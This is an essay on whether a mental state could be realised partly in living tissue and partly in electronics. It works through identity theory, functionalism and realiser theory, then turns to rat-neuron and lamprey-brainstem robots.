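# Hybrids of living and artificial parts, and whether a mental state can be realised in both at once

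## What an animat is, and why the material of a mind came to seem secondary

Some machines have living nerve cells as working parts. *Hybrots* (Potter, DeMarse and colleagues, 2004) describes one in which a dish of cultured neurons in Atlanta moved a robotic drawing arm in Perth, Australia. A camera filmed the drawing, and a computer sent electrical pulses back to the neurons based on how much the drawing still differed from the intended portrait.

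Potter and colleagues wrote that they had not yet demonstrated memory, thought or decision in their cultures. But neurons and electronics produced this machine's behaviour together, so even if it had no thoughts, we can ask whether a mental state in such a system, such as a pain or a wish, would have to belong to the living part. The answer depends mostly on what mental states are, and philosophers worked out their positions on that in the 1950s and 1960s by thinking about quite different cases.

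### One word, two meanings

The usual word for such machines is "animat", which is slightly unfortunate because it originally referred to something with no living matter. The word dates from the mid-1980s and the work of Stewart Wilson, who wanted to study intelligence in its simplest forms. In *Knowledge Growth in an Artificial Animal*, Wilson (1986) placed a simulated animal in an environment and measured how quickly it improved in performance and in generalising from what it perceived. Wilson thought that animals show intelligence by staying alive in real surroundings, so even a crude animal in a crude world might teach us something about intelligence.

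Meyer and Wilson's *From Animals to Animats* collects 62 papers from the first conference on the approach, held in Paris in 1990. One contributor, Dan Wood, described an insect simulated on a Macintosh. Its nervous system consisted of a few dozen simulated neurons, with inputs for sight, pain, hunger, taste and satiation. When certain "muscle" neurons passed a threshold, the program made the insect move, turn or eat. Other researchers built robots. Dean (1998), in *Animats and what they can tell us*, counts both autonomous robots and simulations of animals as animats, and none of those described here has any living parts.

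The second meaning fits the drawing machine. Schweizer, in *Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds*, defines animats as robotic machines with both active biological and artificial components, and credits the definition to Stan Franklin's 1995 book *Artificial Minds*. A leather strap on a robot would not count as an active biological component, because it no longer does anything that living tissue does.

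Potter and colleagues tried to distinguish the two meanings. Their glossary defines an animat as a simulated animal and a "hybrot" as a robot controlled by living neurons, although elsewhere in the same paper "neurally-controlled animats" also include robots. "Hybrot" is useful but narrow, since it excludes, for instance, a living animal steered by a computer. "Animat hybrid" is clumsier but covers both cases. It means any device with active living parts and artificial parts.

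### Pain as a state of the brain

Identity theory, a prominent materialist theory that U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart put forward between 1956 and 1959, offers little support for the idea of a hybrid mind. It holds that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. In the standard example, pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* compares mental states, on this view, to diamonds. A diamond is carbon in a certain lattice, so a piece of cubic zirconia would not be a diamond even if it were just as hard and clear. By the same reasoning, an electronic device that did everything C-fibres do would still not be in pain.

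The argument that has done most to win support for a rival view first appeared in 1967, and Putnam (1975) reprinted it as *The nature of mental states*. He begins by answering a bad objection to identity theory. Some philosophers had argued that pain cannot be a state of the nerves, because people can know that they are in pain without knowing anything about their nerves. But people can also know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, and temperature is still mean molecular kinetic energy. Identity theory is a claim about what pain is, not about what the word "pain" means.

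Putnam then argued that an identity theorist would have to find a physical and chemical state that occurs in every organism in pain and in no others. The brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of this state (Putnam took it as certain that octopuses feel pain). The state would have to be impossible for any physically possible creature that cannot feel pain. The laws of nature would also have to guarantee that any extraterrestrial animal capable of pain could be in this state too.

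Putnam did not think this impossible. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have nearly the same structure, so evolution might conceivably produce the same physical basis for pain everywhere. But that is an ambitious hypothesis, and identity theorists mean their claim to hold for every psychological state, not just pain. A single counterexample would refute it, such as mammals and octopuses both getting hungry but the physical state that goes with hunger differing between them. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists. An identity theorist could reply that "the mammal state or the octopus state" is itself one physical state, but Putnam dismissed that as ad hoc.

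Philosophers call this conclusion multiple realisability, meaning that one type of mental state can occur in physically different systems. Much of Putnam's case for it is conjecture, since he had no physiological comparison of hunger in the two animals. He presented his view as the more plausible of two empirical hypotheses. Later critics have challenged the argument, partly because it lacked this evidence.

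The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly calls it question-begging to argue against identity theory from a hypothetical thinking machine instead of the octopus. The argument assumes that engineers could one day build a thinking machine from something other than brain tissue, but identity theorists deny that a machine without brain states could think.

### Pain as a job

Putnam himself hypothesised that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. Functionalism, the general view, holds that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, which includes what causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. *Functionalism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something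 is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. On this account, any creature with an inner state that plays this role is in pain, whatever the state is made of. Mental states are in this respect like mousetraps, which people make from springs, glue or poison, and which count as mousetraps because they catch mice.

Putnam took the form of his definition from computing. It uses a table with a row for every combination of an inner state and a set of sensory inputs. Each row gives the probability of each possible next state and of each possible movement. For example, a system in state S1 with food in view might go to state S2 with probability 0.9 and reach forward with probability 0.8. S1 has no description beyond its place in the table. A system has this functional organisation if it has distinct states, of any kind, that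 lead to one another and to movements with those probabilities. But Putnam assumed a physical specification of the sense organs and motor organs, so his definition leaves the material open only for what lies between them.

Putnam's creature must have something like an order of preferences, be able to learn from experience, and have sensors that normally signal damage to its body, with those signals ranking very low among its preferences. An input labelled "pain" is therefore not enough. Wood's insect had one, but it learned nothing during its lifetime, so it would not qualify.

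Putnam also excluded any organism that divides into parts which separately have the right kind of organisation. He wanted to avoid attributing pain to a swarm of bees as well as to the individual bees. This condition is awkward for hybrids because its wording does not settle what happens when only one of the parts, such as a living animal inside a larger machine, could feel pain by itself.

Putnam's positive reason for thinking that the mammal and the octopus share an organisation starts from the fact that people judge what state an animal is in by its behaviour. An animal whose behaviour never seemed directed towards drinking would not count as thirsty. Similar behaviour in two systems is some reason to suspect a similar organisation inside them, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. This seems right, but it supports only a rough likeness, as Putnam himself said,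 and that likeness comes partly from how people identify thirst in the first place. It remains open whether a rough likeness is enough for pain.

### What a realiser is

The relation between a role and the thing that fills it is easier to see in arithmetic. A pocket calculator can add 47 and 38 with electronic circuits, a Victorian machine with gears and levers, and a clerk with a pencil and notepad. Schweizer uses the same three examples to make the point about Turing machines (idealised computers that follow a finite list of instructions), and adds a fourth in which a toilet roll serves as the machine's tape and an empty beer can stands for each 1.

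To do the sum, the calculator holds the carried 1 as a pattern of voltage, the machine as the position of a wheel, and the clerk as a pencil mark on the notepad. These states have almost nothing physical in common. Each is the carried 1 because adding 7 and 8 produced it and because it raises the next column by one. Each is a realiser, meaning the physical state that plays this role in its own system. If functionalism is true, C-fibre stimulation realises human pain in roughly the way the pencil mark realises the clerk's carried 1.

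Functionalists disagree about what the word "pain" refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes role functionalists, for whom pain is the higher-level property of having some state or other that plays the role, from realiser functionalists, for whom pain in humans is the C-fibre stimulation itself. The distinction affects whether a person and a hybrid could be in the same state. According to role functionalism, they literally could. According to realiser functionalism, if different physical states play the role in each, the person and the hybrid are in different states and share only the higher-level property of having a state that plays it. Most of the interest in hybrids comes from role functionalism.

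### Feeling and believing

Pain is a tricky example to build a general theory on because it hurts as well as having a role. Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" for experience as it feels to the one who has it, and "qualia" for its felt qualities, such as the hurting of a burn or the look of a red light. Beliefs and desires seem different. The belief that it will snow tomorrow has a content that a sentence can state, and a person can believe that content or want it to be true. Such states are called propositional attitudes because they are attitudes towards a proposition.

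Functionalism has usually looked more convincing for states such as beliefs than for sensations. A belief can fairly naturally be described as a state that comes from perception or inference and combines with desires to produce action, with little left out, but this kind of description seems much less adequate for the feeling of pain. Some philosophers therefore accept functionalism about beliefs and reject it about sensations. Others, including Jerry Fodor, use it to explain reasoning and set qualia aside. The boundary between the two kinds of state is not sharp. Many philosophers now hold that experiences also represent the world and that thoughts have some feel to them.

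Even a rough boundary matters for hybrids, because a hybrid might have the states on one side of it without those on the other. A machine with circuits where a person has visual brain tissue might believe that the light is red and stop the car, yet have no experience of red, or one quite unlike a human's. A dish of living neurons might conceivably have some faint feeling and no beliefs. Schweizer adds that a system may or may not share a human mind's internal processing. Two systems could both believe that 47 and 38 make 85 but have reached that belief by entirely different steps. Asking whether any of these devices has a mind like ours is therefore too broad, because a device could resemble us in some of these respects and not in others.

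### A state with parts of both kinds

In Putnam's examples, each creature's pain is realised in one kind of material, or nearly so, which means that none is quite a hybrid. The material is mammalian brain tissue in the mammal, octopus tissue in the octopus, and silicon in the android that later functionalists added. But the definition does not require a single material. Putnam remarked that even a body together with a soul, if there are such things, could have the right functional organisation, and a body and a soul are presumably less alike than a neuron and a transistor.

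A device can also have parts of both kinds without realising a mental state in both. A person with a steel hip has living and artificial parts, but no one thinks the hip helps to realise her beliefs. The drawing machine may be similar. If it had had any mental state, that state might have been realised entirely in the dish in Atlanta, with the arm in Perth serving only as a limb.

The familiar question about artificial minds is whether a system made wholly of silicon could have a mental state. Hybrids add the question of whether a single mental state, such as a pain or a belief, could have a realiser that is part living and part artificial. Suppose a clerk adding a long column has to carry 12, and he writes the 1 on his notepad and sets a brass wheel to 2. The carried 12 is the pencil mark and the wheel together, not either one alone, because together they add 12 to the next column. A mental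 state with a mixed realiser would be similar, with living cells in place of the pencil mark and a circuit in place of the wheel.

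## The argument that function, not material, picks out the parts of a mind

The five-step argument for mixed realisers rests on functionalism and on one claim about how cells and circuits can affect each other.

1. A mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states.
2. Whatever plays that role in a system therefore realises the state in that system, whatever its material.
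3. If living cells and circuits can affect each other in the ways that the role requires, then something made of both can play the role.
4. Living cells and circuits can affect each other in those ways.
5. So a mental state could have a realiser that is partly living and partly artificial.

An identity theorist will reject step 1. Step 4 is a factual claim, and how plausible it is depends on the mental state. The drawing machine showed that neurons and electronics can exchange signals, which would be enough for a very simple role. The role of pain may require far more, and Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith have both stressed how much functional detail there is in neurons' activity. The argument depends mostly on step 2, and the reason for that step is clearest in how functionalists define mental states.

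### A definition that leaves out the material

It is hard to define pain by its role without the definition becoming circular. Pain produces anxiety and a desire for relief, but those are mental states too, and a functionalist has to define them partly by their relation to pain. In 1972 David Lewis avoided this problem by adapting a technique of Frank Ramsey's, and Lewis's method is now standard. The method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is to take a theory of how mental states interact, join its claims into one long sentence, replace each name of a mental state with a variable, and put "there are states such that" in front.

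Ned Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, tries this on a theory that he admits is moronic, in which sitting on a tack causes pain, and pain causes anxiety and saying "ouch". The definition of pain is then:

x is in pain = ∃P ∃Q [sitting on a tack causes P, and P causes both Q and saying "ouch", and x is in P]

The symbol ∃P means "there is a state P". P stands where "pain" stood and Q where "anxiety" stood, so the right-hand side contains no mental word. A serious theory T would have many mental terms, say n of them. If "pain" is the seventeenth, the definition becomes:

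x is in pain = ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁ … Fₙ, i₁ …, o₁ …) and x is in F₁₇]

Here the i's are inputs, such as injuries, and the o's are outputs, such as wincing. In words, a system is in pain if some set of states jointly fits the whole theory and the system is in the state that has pain's place in that theory. This avoids circularity because the sentence defines all the mental states together.

The formula does not limit what the F's are made of. A functionalist who is also a materialist can add that every F must be physical, but the F's need not all be the same kind of physical state. F₃ could be a pattern of firing in living cells and F₁₇ a voltage. A single F could also be a compound, such as firing in these cells together with a voltage in that circuit, as long as the compound has the right causes and effects. This is why step 2 allows mixed realisers.

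Material still matters when a functionalist theory specifies inputs and outputs, as it did with Putnam's sense organs and motor organs. Block observes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that Lewis's method removes the mental terms but keeps the terms for inputs and outputs. If T mentions tacks and "ouch", a dish of neurons with no skin or voice cannot be in pain, whatever happens inside it. Block worries that a theory fitted closely to human bodies would exclude creatures whose limbs end in wheels. It would also exclude many hybrids, whose only inputs are electrical pulses. A functionalist has to decide whether such pulses are the right kind of input before it makes sense to ask about the states between input and output.

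### A counting machine made of cells and circuitry

Block's simplest example is a two-state machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s.

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 arrives | prints "Odd", goes to S2 | prints "Even", goes to S1 |

As in Putnam's version, S1 is defined only by its place in the table. Block mentions gears and electronics as possible realisers, but the machine could also be a hybrid.

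Suppose an engineer builds the machine so that a cluster of living neurons fires steadily in S1 and a small circuit holds a high voltage in S2. When a 1 arrives while the neurons are firing, the wiring turns the circuit on, stops the neurons firing and prints "Odd". When a 1 arrives while the circuit is on, the circuit turns itself off, sets the neurons firing again and prints "Even". This machine fits the table as well as one made entirely of silicon. Nobody would say it has a mind, but the definition of S1 has the same form as the definition of pain.

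The match between a system and the machine table must be more than a coincidence. Someone could shout "one" at a bucket of water twice, then label its condition at the first shout S1 and at the second S2, and count the heat it exchanged with its surroundings as "Odd" the first time and "Even" the second. If that were enough, almost anything would realise the machine. Block therefore requires that the system would also have behaved as the table specifies if the inputs had been different. The same condition stops the argument about hybrids from succeeding too easily. If an experimenter recorded a dish of neurons and later matched its activity, moment by moment, to the stages of someone's reasoning, this would not show that the dish reasoned.

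The half-living counting machine is a mixed system, but at any moment its current state is realised in only one of the two materials. A small change to the design gives a state realised in both at once. Suppose the neurons are either firing or silent, the circuit is either on or off, and each 1 in the input switches one of them, no matter which. The machine is now in S1 when both are active or both inactive, and in S2 when exactly one is active. Because S1 and S2 depend on the neurons and the circuit together, an engineer who examined only one of them could not tell whether the count was odd or even.

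Step 4 is much more demanding for beliefs than for counting. Block notes that a functionalist cannot list beliefs as one might list sensations, because there may be no limit to their number and because they come in related families. Anyone who can believe that John loves Mary can also believe that Mary loves John. Jerry Fodor explains this by proposing that the brain contains a "language of thought", a system of symbols that can be rearranged like words. If he is right, a mixed belief might have a symbol for John in living tissue and a symbol for Mary in a chip. Some process would then have to be able to swap the two, and so to treat a living symbol and an electronic one alike.

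### Where a mixed state is

Sydney Shoemaker's 1981 distinction between core and total realisers helps in deciding whether S1, in the first version of the machine, is in the dish alone or in the dish and the circuit together. *Two Views of Realization* (Robert A. Wilson, 2001) defines both terms. The core realiser of a property is a state of the specific part of a system that people would most readily pick out as playing a crucial causal role in producing or sustaining the property. The total realiser is a state of the whole relevant system, including the core, that is enough to guarantee the property.

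C-fibre stimulation is at best the core realiser of pain, because it has its usual effects only when other parts of the nervous system are active too. Similarly, if a woman's blood pressure is 120/80, the core realiser might be her strong heart and clogged arteries. The total realiser adds the state of her capillaries, her veins and the rest of her circulation. It excludes her hair colour, which is not a state of her circulatory system, and the oxygen in the room, which her circulation needs but which is only a background condition.

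In the first counting machine, the core realiser of S1 is the firing of the neurons. The total realiser also includes the wiring and the idle circuit, because the same firing in an isolated dish would not count anything. So S1 is in the dish if a state is where its core realiser is, but spread across both materials if a state is where its total realiser is. In the second version, the core realiser also includes both materials. Many real hybrids are probably closer to the first version. The total realiser is mixed whenever electronics give the activity of living cells its role and count as part of the system, so step 5 is rather easy to satisfy in those cases, though a mixed core is a much stronger claim.

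In *Reduce Them All*, Pober (2022) identifies mental states with core realisers and compares them to video displays. A liquid-crystal screen and an old cathode-ray tube work very differently, but each has a component that lights up pixels, and that component does the displaying. If pains are like this, moving the core of a pain from a brain to circuitry need not change what the pain is or where it is, and only hybrids with mixed cores would have mixed mental states.

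What counts as a core realiser depends partly on who is looking. Robert Wilson says the cause that stands out varies with the questions people ask and what they already know. A biologist might pick out the neurons in the counting machine, while an engineer repairing it might pick out a switch in the wiring. Total realisers avoid this problem, but finding one requires first knowing what belongs to the system. It is unclear, for example, whether the camera in Perth is part of the drawing machine's mind, if it has one, or part of its surroundings. Wilson thinks that some mental states have "wide" realisers, which extend beyond the individual.

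Lawrence Shapiro argues in *Functionalism and mental boundaries* (2013) that functionalism cannot settle where a mind's boundaries lie. He discusses the claim that a person's mind can extend into objects outside the body, and he thinks functionalism makes it too easy to argue for or against this claim. The definition in terms of T fixes how the states must be related but not how far their realisers extend, so any principled boundary has to come from somewhere else. This seems right, and it limits what the five steps can establish. *The What And Where Of Mental States* distinguishes the nature of a mental state from its composition and its location. The five steps start from a view about nature and reach a conclusion about composition, so a functionalist could accept all of them and still not know where a hybrid's pain was.

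### Hybrids without attachment

Schweizer extends the argument to parts that are not physical. He reasons that if function picks out the parts of a thinking system, a hybrid could combine an artificial device with an abstract structure that came from human beings, such as the organisation of human thought or the meanings of a human language.

Schweizer names three features he considers essential to human mental identity: internal processing structure, conscious experience and the content of propositional attitudes. He regards the processing structure, the abstract plan on which human thinking works, as the product of a very long evolution. Conscious experience largely determines how people think of themselves from the inside, and the content of a person's attitudes lets others explain her actions as rational. He imagines one robot with a human processing structure and another that shares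 only the content of human attitudes.

Schweizer's extension changes what "hybrid" means. Both of his robots have wholly artificial realisers, so neither is an example of step 5. The first is a hybrid only because its processing structure is biological in origin, but history doesn't matter in functionalism. If engineers who had never studied human beings happened to design the same structure, their robot would have the same functional states as Schweizer's, but only his would have a human component. His extension is better understood as a claim about where a mind's organisation came from than about what realises its states. History may matter more for content, since on some theories the meaning of a word depends on the community that uses it.

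Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) write in *Cognition spaces* that hybridity "no longer resides solely in physical attachment", by which they mean that it can also lie in continuing interaction. One of their examples is a slime mould, a single giant cell that grows as a network of tubes. When an experimenter puts it on a layout of channels with food at certain points, it tends to settle on short routes between them. Solé and colleagues describe this as minimising the sum of ½(L/D)Q² over all the tubes, where L is a tube's length, D is how easily it conducts and Q is the flow through it. The flow into every junction must equal the flow out, except at the points of supply and demand. The layout fixes the lengths, and the mould changes the conductivities as it grows. The route therefore depends on both, although their only physical connection is that the mould grows on the layout.

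Their other main example is less convincing. Xenobots are small living machines that researchers build from animal cells. Solé and colleagues count the experimenters, the AI design tools and the robotic equipment as parts of one extended network, which makes it unclear where the organism ends. But once a designer has finished her work, her current state doesn't affect what the xenobot does next. She helped bring it into existence, but she is much further from being part of its total realiser than even the oxygen in the room is from being part of the total realiser of blood pressure. There is a better case for counting the channel walls as part of the system, because they constrain the mould's flow at every moment. The same test, whether a part's current state affects what the system does, would apply to the pairs of people and language models that Solé and colleagues class as "integrated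 hybrids", in which perception, control and decision-making are spread across both.

### How much detail belongs in the role

Whether two systems share a state depends on how much detail the theory includes, a difficulty philosophers call the grain problem. If the table for the counting machine also gave the time each step takes, a machine with slow neurons in it would no longer share S1 with one made of fast transistors. If the table left out "Odd" and "Even" and required only that each input switch the machine from one state to the other, a bedside lamp with a push button would also have S1. As the description becomes more detailed, the number of things that share a state falls from a great many to almost none.

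In *Multiple realizability revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1999) objected to the whole case for multiple realisability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, they argued that its defenders describe minds coarsely and brains finely. A human and an octopus both count as hungry because of a loose similarity, while small differences between their brains count as different realisers. Bechtel and Mundale expected mental states and brain states to match across species if both were described at the same level of detail. They pointed to neuroscientists, who map brain areas by comparing species and by using psychological measures. Experiments on macaques have revealed much about human vision, which would be odd if the two species saw by unrelated means.

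Mark Couch made a related point about the octopus eye, which Putnam had given as an example of evolution producing nearly the same structure twice. Octopus and primate eyes differ in structure, with different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing. They also differ in function, since they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds.

It is not obvious how to follow the advice to use one grain throughout. The blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* describes a series of psychological properties from coarse to fine (vision, colour vision, three-colour vision), but says it is hard to see what the matching series for brain tissue would be. Bechtel and Mundale also limited their claim to organic life forms, so it does not directly concern circuits.

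Molecular evidence may count against hybrids. John Bickle has pointed to a chain of molecular signals that helps turn short-term memories into long-term ones in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. By altering a single protein in the chain, experimenters have produced animals that have intact short-term memory but cannot form lasting memories. If memory should be defined at this level of detail, the octopus may be much more like us than Putnam supposed, and a memory chip much less like us.

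Shapiro turned the worry into a dilemma. He argued that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realisations of a corkscrew, because the difference in metal does not affect how they pull corks. Devices that do differ in relevant ways are likely to have so little in common that the only laws true of both are "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. The same applies to a hybrid. If its circuit resembles the surrounding neurons in every respect that matters, it is not a new kind of realiser. If it does not, the hybrid may share no interesting state with a human being.

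The first possibility still allows for hybrids, as an example of Pober's shows. Two watches have identical arrangements of gears, brass in one and aluminium in the other, and a watchmaker could swap gears between them. Pober denies that this is multiple realisation, since both sets of gears are metal and their differences do not affect how the watches work. But a watch with both brass and aluminium gears would still tell the time. If a circuit could replace neural tissue as an aluminium gear replaces a brass one, a mind could have a mixed realiser even if Shapiro were right that this was not multiple realisation. An identity theorist might even accept such a mind, by counting the tissue and the circuit as one broad physical kind.

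The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer, and functionalists have several replies. One is that very fine descriptions of a state's role cannot be right even for human beings. Block and Fodor imagined two people who stub their toes, one of whom says "damn" and the other "darn". If the theory includes that difference, their pains have different roles, and so do all the states connected with those pains, which leaves the two people with almost no mental states in common. So anyone who believes that people share mental states needs a coarser description, whether or not hybrids are possible.

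The work of the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn suggests how to choose a grain of description. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, takes out a phone and dials 9 and then 1. We can easily predict from what he saw, knows and intends that he will dial another 1. A description of his nerves and muscles would miss this pattern, because there are countless physical ways to learn the emergency number and to dial it. On this view, the right grain is the one at which such regularities appear, and this regularity is not trivial. It would also hold for a pedestrian with a partly artificial memory, if he remembered the number.

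Carl Gillett replies that Shapiro looks for the realised property and its realisers in the same thing. Gillett allows a whole to have the realised property while its parts have the realising ones. This view fits hybrids well, since nobody expects a neuron or a transistor to have a belief. The parts could be quite different from one another while the whole still does the same job.

Many functionalists would say that thinking is computing and that computations can run on anything. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, suspect that this idea explains why philosophers find multiple realisability so obvious, and they think the idea is mistaken. They distinguish two meanings of "abstract". A Turing machine is abstract in the same way as a number, because it has no physical properties. A description of a brain as computing is abstract only because it leaves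 out detail. A physicist's description of a ball rolling down a slope also leaves out detail, and nobody concludes from it that the ball is multiply realised. There might be only a few materials from which a working physical computer can be made.

Gualtiero Piccinini, the main target of this criticism, calls computation "medium-independent". A mousetrap has to deal with mice, but a computing process responds only to differences along some dimension in whatever carries its signals, so any material that can vary in that way will do. Polger and Shapiro rightly object that Piccinini defines medium independence partly in terms of multiple realisability, so it cannot be used to prove that minds are multiply realisable. The idea is still useful as a hypothesis about particular bits of tissue. A chip that sends the same signals at the same times could join a group of neurons if only the timing of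 their firing matters to the rest of the brain, but not if their chemistry matters as well.

The functionalist therefore has to choose a theory. Block calls the view "conceptual functionalism" if T consists of common sense about the mind and "psychofunctionalism" if T comes from scientific psychology. Common sense is coarse enough that many hybrids could satisfy it, but critics have wondered whether the economy of Bolivia might satisfy it too. A scientific theory would exclude the economy of Bolivia, but could also exclude a hybrid, or a Martian, that was in pain by every ordinary test. Because of this grain problem, step 4 has no definite content until someone says which details of living cells matter to the state in question, although the problem does not refute step 2.

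In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* (2023), Nicolas Rouleau and Levin firmly favour coarse descriptions. (Levin also co-wrote *Cognition spaces*.) They complain that scientists call a process "learning" in an animal but only "adaptation" in a slime mould, even when they cannot distinguish the two by measurement. They define learning as a change in a system's outputs that depends on its history of inputs, and they find it or something like it in single cells, plants, hybrots and even some non-living materials. This definition is reasonable for finding neglected similarities, but it also covers a material that keeps a trace of how it was magnetised, so it is hard to see how meeting it could support any conclusion about minds.

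The step from cognition to sentience, which Rouleau and Levin use to mean the capacity for subjective experience, is weaker still. They accept that no method measures experience directly and that scientists can only infer it from behaviour and other outward signs. They recommend hybrots for testing ideas about cognition, because cells that receive feedback from a body or a simulated world behave in a more goal-directed way than cells without it. But they say that whether such systems feel anything is unknown, since the same behaviour could in principle occur without sentience.

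## Rat neurons steering a simulated animal and a robot

Around 2000, engineers began to test how closely living nerve cells and electronics could work together. In *The Neurally Controlled Animat*, DeMarse, Wagenaar and colleagues (2001) described cells from rat cortex that steered a computer-generated animal around a virtual world. Later experiments used robots, some of which avoided obstacles or kept up with a moving target. The behaviour looks purposeful, but it is not obvious whether the purpose comes from the cells, from the software that reads and stimulates them, or from the experimenters, who decided which activity would produce which movement.

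### How a dish of cells gets a body

To make such a culture, researchers take cortical tissue from rat embryos, separate it into single cells and put a drop containing thousands of them in a dish. The cells survive and grow new connections in a thin layer. The floor of the dish contains a multi-electrode array, a grid of about 60 electrodes, each roughly the size of a cell. When a neuron fires, the voltage just outside it briefly changes, and a nearby electrode records the change as a "spike". An electrode can also deliver a pulse that makes nearby neurons fire. Potter and DeMarse kept cultures alive for over two years by sealing the dishes against infection and evaporation.

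The array records the culture's activity only roughly, because 60 electrodes cannot track thousands of cells individually. Each pulse also briefly obscures the recording.

An experimenter can stimulate a culture with pulses fixed in advance or in a closed loop, where the culture's output changes the input it receives next. Animals live in closed loops, since turning the head changes what the eyes see. Potter and colleagues argued that nervous systems evolved to control bodies, so a culture with a body may reveal more than one without. They contrasted an embodied culture with the restrained, anaesthetised animals used in much laboratory work, whose actions barely affect what they sense.

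In the 2001 animat, the array recorded the cells' activity. Software sorted this activity into patterns and matched each pattern to a movement, which the simulated animal then made. The computer sent the result back to the culture as electrical pulses within about 100 milliseconds, and the cycle began again.

The culture supplied the changing patterns of activity, and the pulses could alter them. But cultured neurons also fire spontaneously, so movement alone shows very little. DeMarse and colleagues set out to study how the simulated animal's behaviour changed as it interacted with its surroundings, which does not by itself show that it learned. Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008) wrote in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* that earlier animats either had no defined goal or avoided obstacles and followed objects in a fixed way, without learning.

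The group's first robot had the same limitation. DeMarse, Wagenaar and Potter (2002), in *The Neurally-controlled Artificial Animal*, connected a culture to a Khepera, a small commercial robot, in a circular pen with eight infrared emitters around the edge. The robot's sensors measured its distance from the emitters, and the computer used these distances to time the pulses it sent to the culture. MIT Technology Review's *Rat-Brained Robot* (2002) called the machine a thinker, but also reported that it moved on an apparently chaotic path. Potter had seen some stimuli change the cells for several days but was still looking for evidence of learning.

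In a 2003 announcement from Georgia Tech, Potter gave a common definition of learning as a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. A lasting change in the cells therefore counts as learning only if behaviour also changes because of what happened to the system. That cause is hard to establish because cultures also drift on their own.

### Robots that follow and avoid

Another of Potter's robots, a wheeled Koala, approached a smaller robot and tracked it at a set distance while a computer drove the smaller one around at random. The group had noticed that a culture responds unusually strongly to the second of two pulses if they are less than 30 milliseconds apart, and unusually weakly if the gap is between 100 and 500 milliseconds. Alexander Shkolnik used this to steer the robot. The computer converted the target's distance into a gap between two pulses, and the size of the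 culture's response set how far the Koala moved towards the target.

The cells contributed the relation between gap and response, which nobody had programmed. But the researchers found that relation by measurement and then chose a code for distance that made it useful. A computer that stored the same relation as a table could presumably have followed the target just as well.

Kevin Warwick and colleagues at the University of Reading used a culture of tens of thousands of rat neurons to steer a Miabot, another small wheeled robot, away from obstacles. As *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* describes, they first searched the culture for pairs of electrodes where a pulse at one reliably produced activity at the other, and chose one pair. When the robot met an obstacle, the computer sent a pulse to the first electrode in the pair, and the neurons' response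 at the second made the robot turn.

The cells carried a signal from one electrode to another, and the experimenters decided that this signal would make the robot turn. If the experimenters had used the signal to drive the robot forward, the cells would have responded to the first pulse in the same way, but the robot would have hit the wall. It would therefore be misleading to say that the culture avoided obstacles, although the robot did.

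This argument could also wrongly imply that a person's brain plays no part in reaching for a cup, since the neurons that move the hand do so only because nerves happen to run from them to the right muscles. The difference is that a baby's brain gradually adjusts its activity to its body through practice, whereas the experimenters made the adjustment for the Reading robot by choosing a pathway that already worked.

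Novellino, D'Angelo and colleagues (2007), in *Connecting Neurons to a Mobile Robot*, tried to have the culture do some of the adjusting. The firing rates at two groups of electrodes set the speeds of a Khepera robot's two wheels as it moved among wooden cylinders. After a collision, the culture received a rapid train of pulses meant to "punish" it, and with repetition the robot collided less often. Mussa-Ivaldi, Alford and colleagues (2010) called this result very preliminary in their review of the field, *New perspectives on the dialogue between brains and machines*.

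### A brainstem with its wiring intact

A slightly older robot used intact tissue. In *Connecting Brains to Robots*, Reger, Fleming and colleagues (2000) connected a Khepera to the brainstem of a lamprey, an eel-like fish. They removed the whole brain from a lamprey larva and kept it alive in a cooled salt solution. They chose a circuit that receives signals from the balance organs and helps keep the body upright during swimming.

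The robot had a light sensor on each side. Brighter light on one side sent more frequent pulses to the balance pathway on that side of the brain. Two more electrodes recorded from neurons that normally send movement commands to the spinal cord, and the firing rate on each side set the speed of the wheel on that side. Most of the excitation crossed the midline of the brain, so a light on the left made the right wheel turn faster and the robot swung left, towards the light. In some preparations, connections that stayed on one side had more influence, and the robot turned away from the light.

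The cells did more here than in the Reading robot, because the crossed pathway was part of the animal's own anatomy. But the lamprey uses this pathway for balance, and it became a way of finding light only because the experimenters put light sensors where the balance organs had been. In 1984, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had described imaginary vehicles with no living parts that turn towards light because of crossed wires between their sensors and wheels.

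Karniel, Kositsky and colleagues (2005), in *Computational analysis in vitro*, tested how complicated the tissue's contribution was by trying to replace it with an equation. A simple one did well:

yₜ = Wxₜ + Vyₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the pair of stimuli at time t, and yₜ is the pair of responses. The weights in W give the effect of each stimulus, and those in V give the effect of the responses a moment earlier. This model predicted the robot's behaviour better than more elaborate equations that ignored the earlier responses.

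They also estimated how many variables are needed to predict the tissue's response to an input. They connected the tissue to simulated devices with a known number of variables, counted the variables in the combined system, and subtracted the device's. To count them, they used the fact that the present state of a closed system determines the next one, so a plot of the system's path never crosses itself if it includes enough variables. One preparation gave a total of four with a two-variable device and six with a four-variable device, so the tissue accounted for two each time. In another preparation, the tissue accounted for three. These numbers describe the combined signal at one electrode, and individual neurons are surely more complicated.

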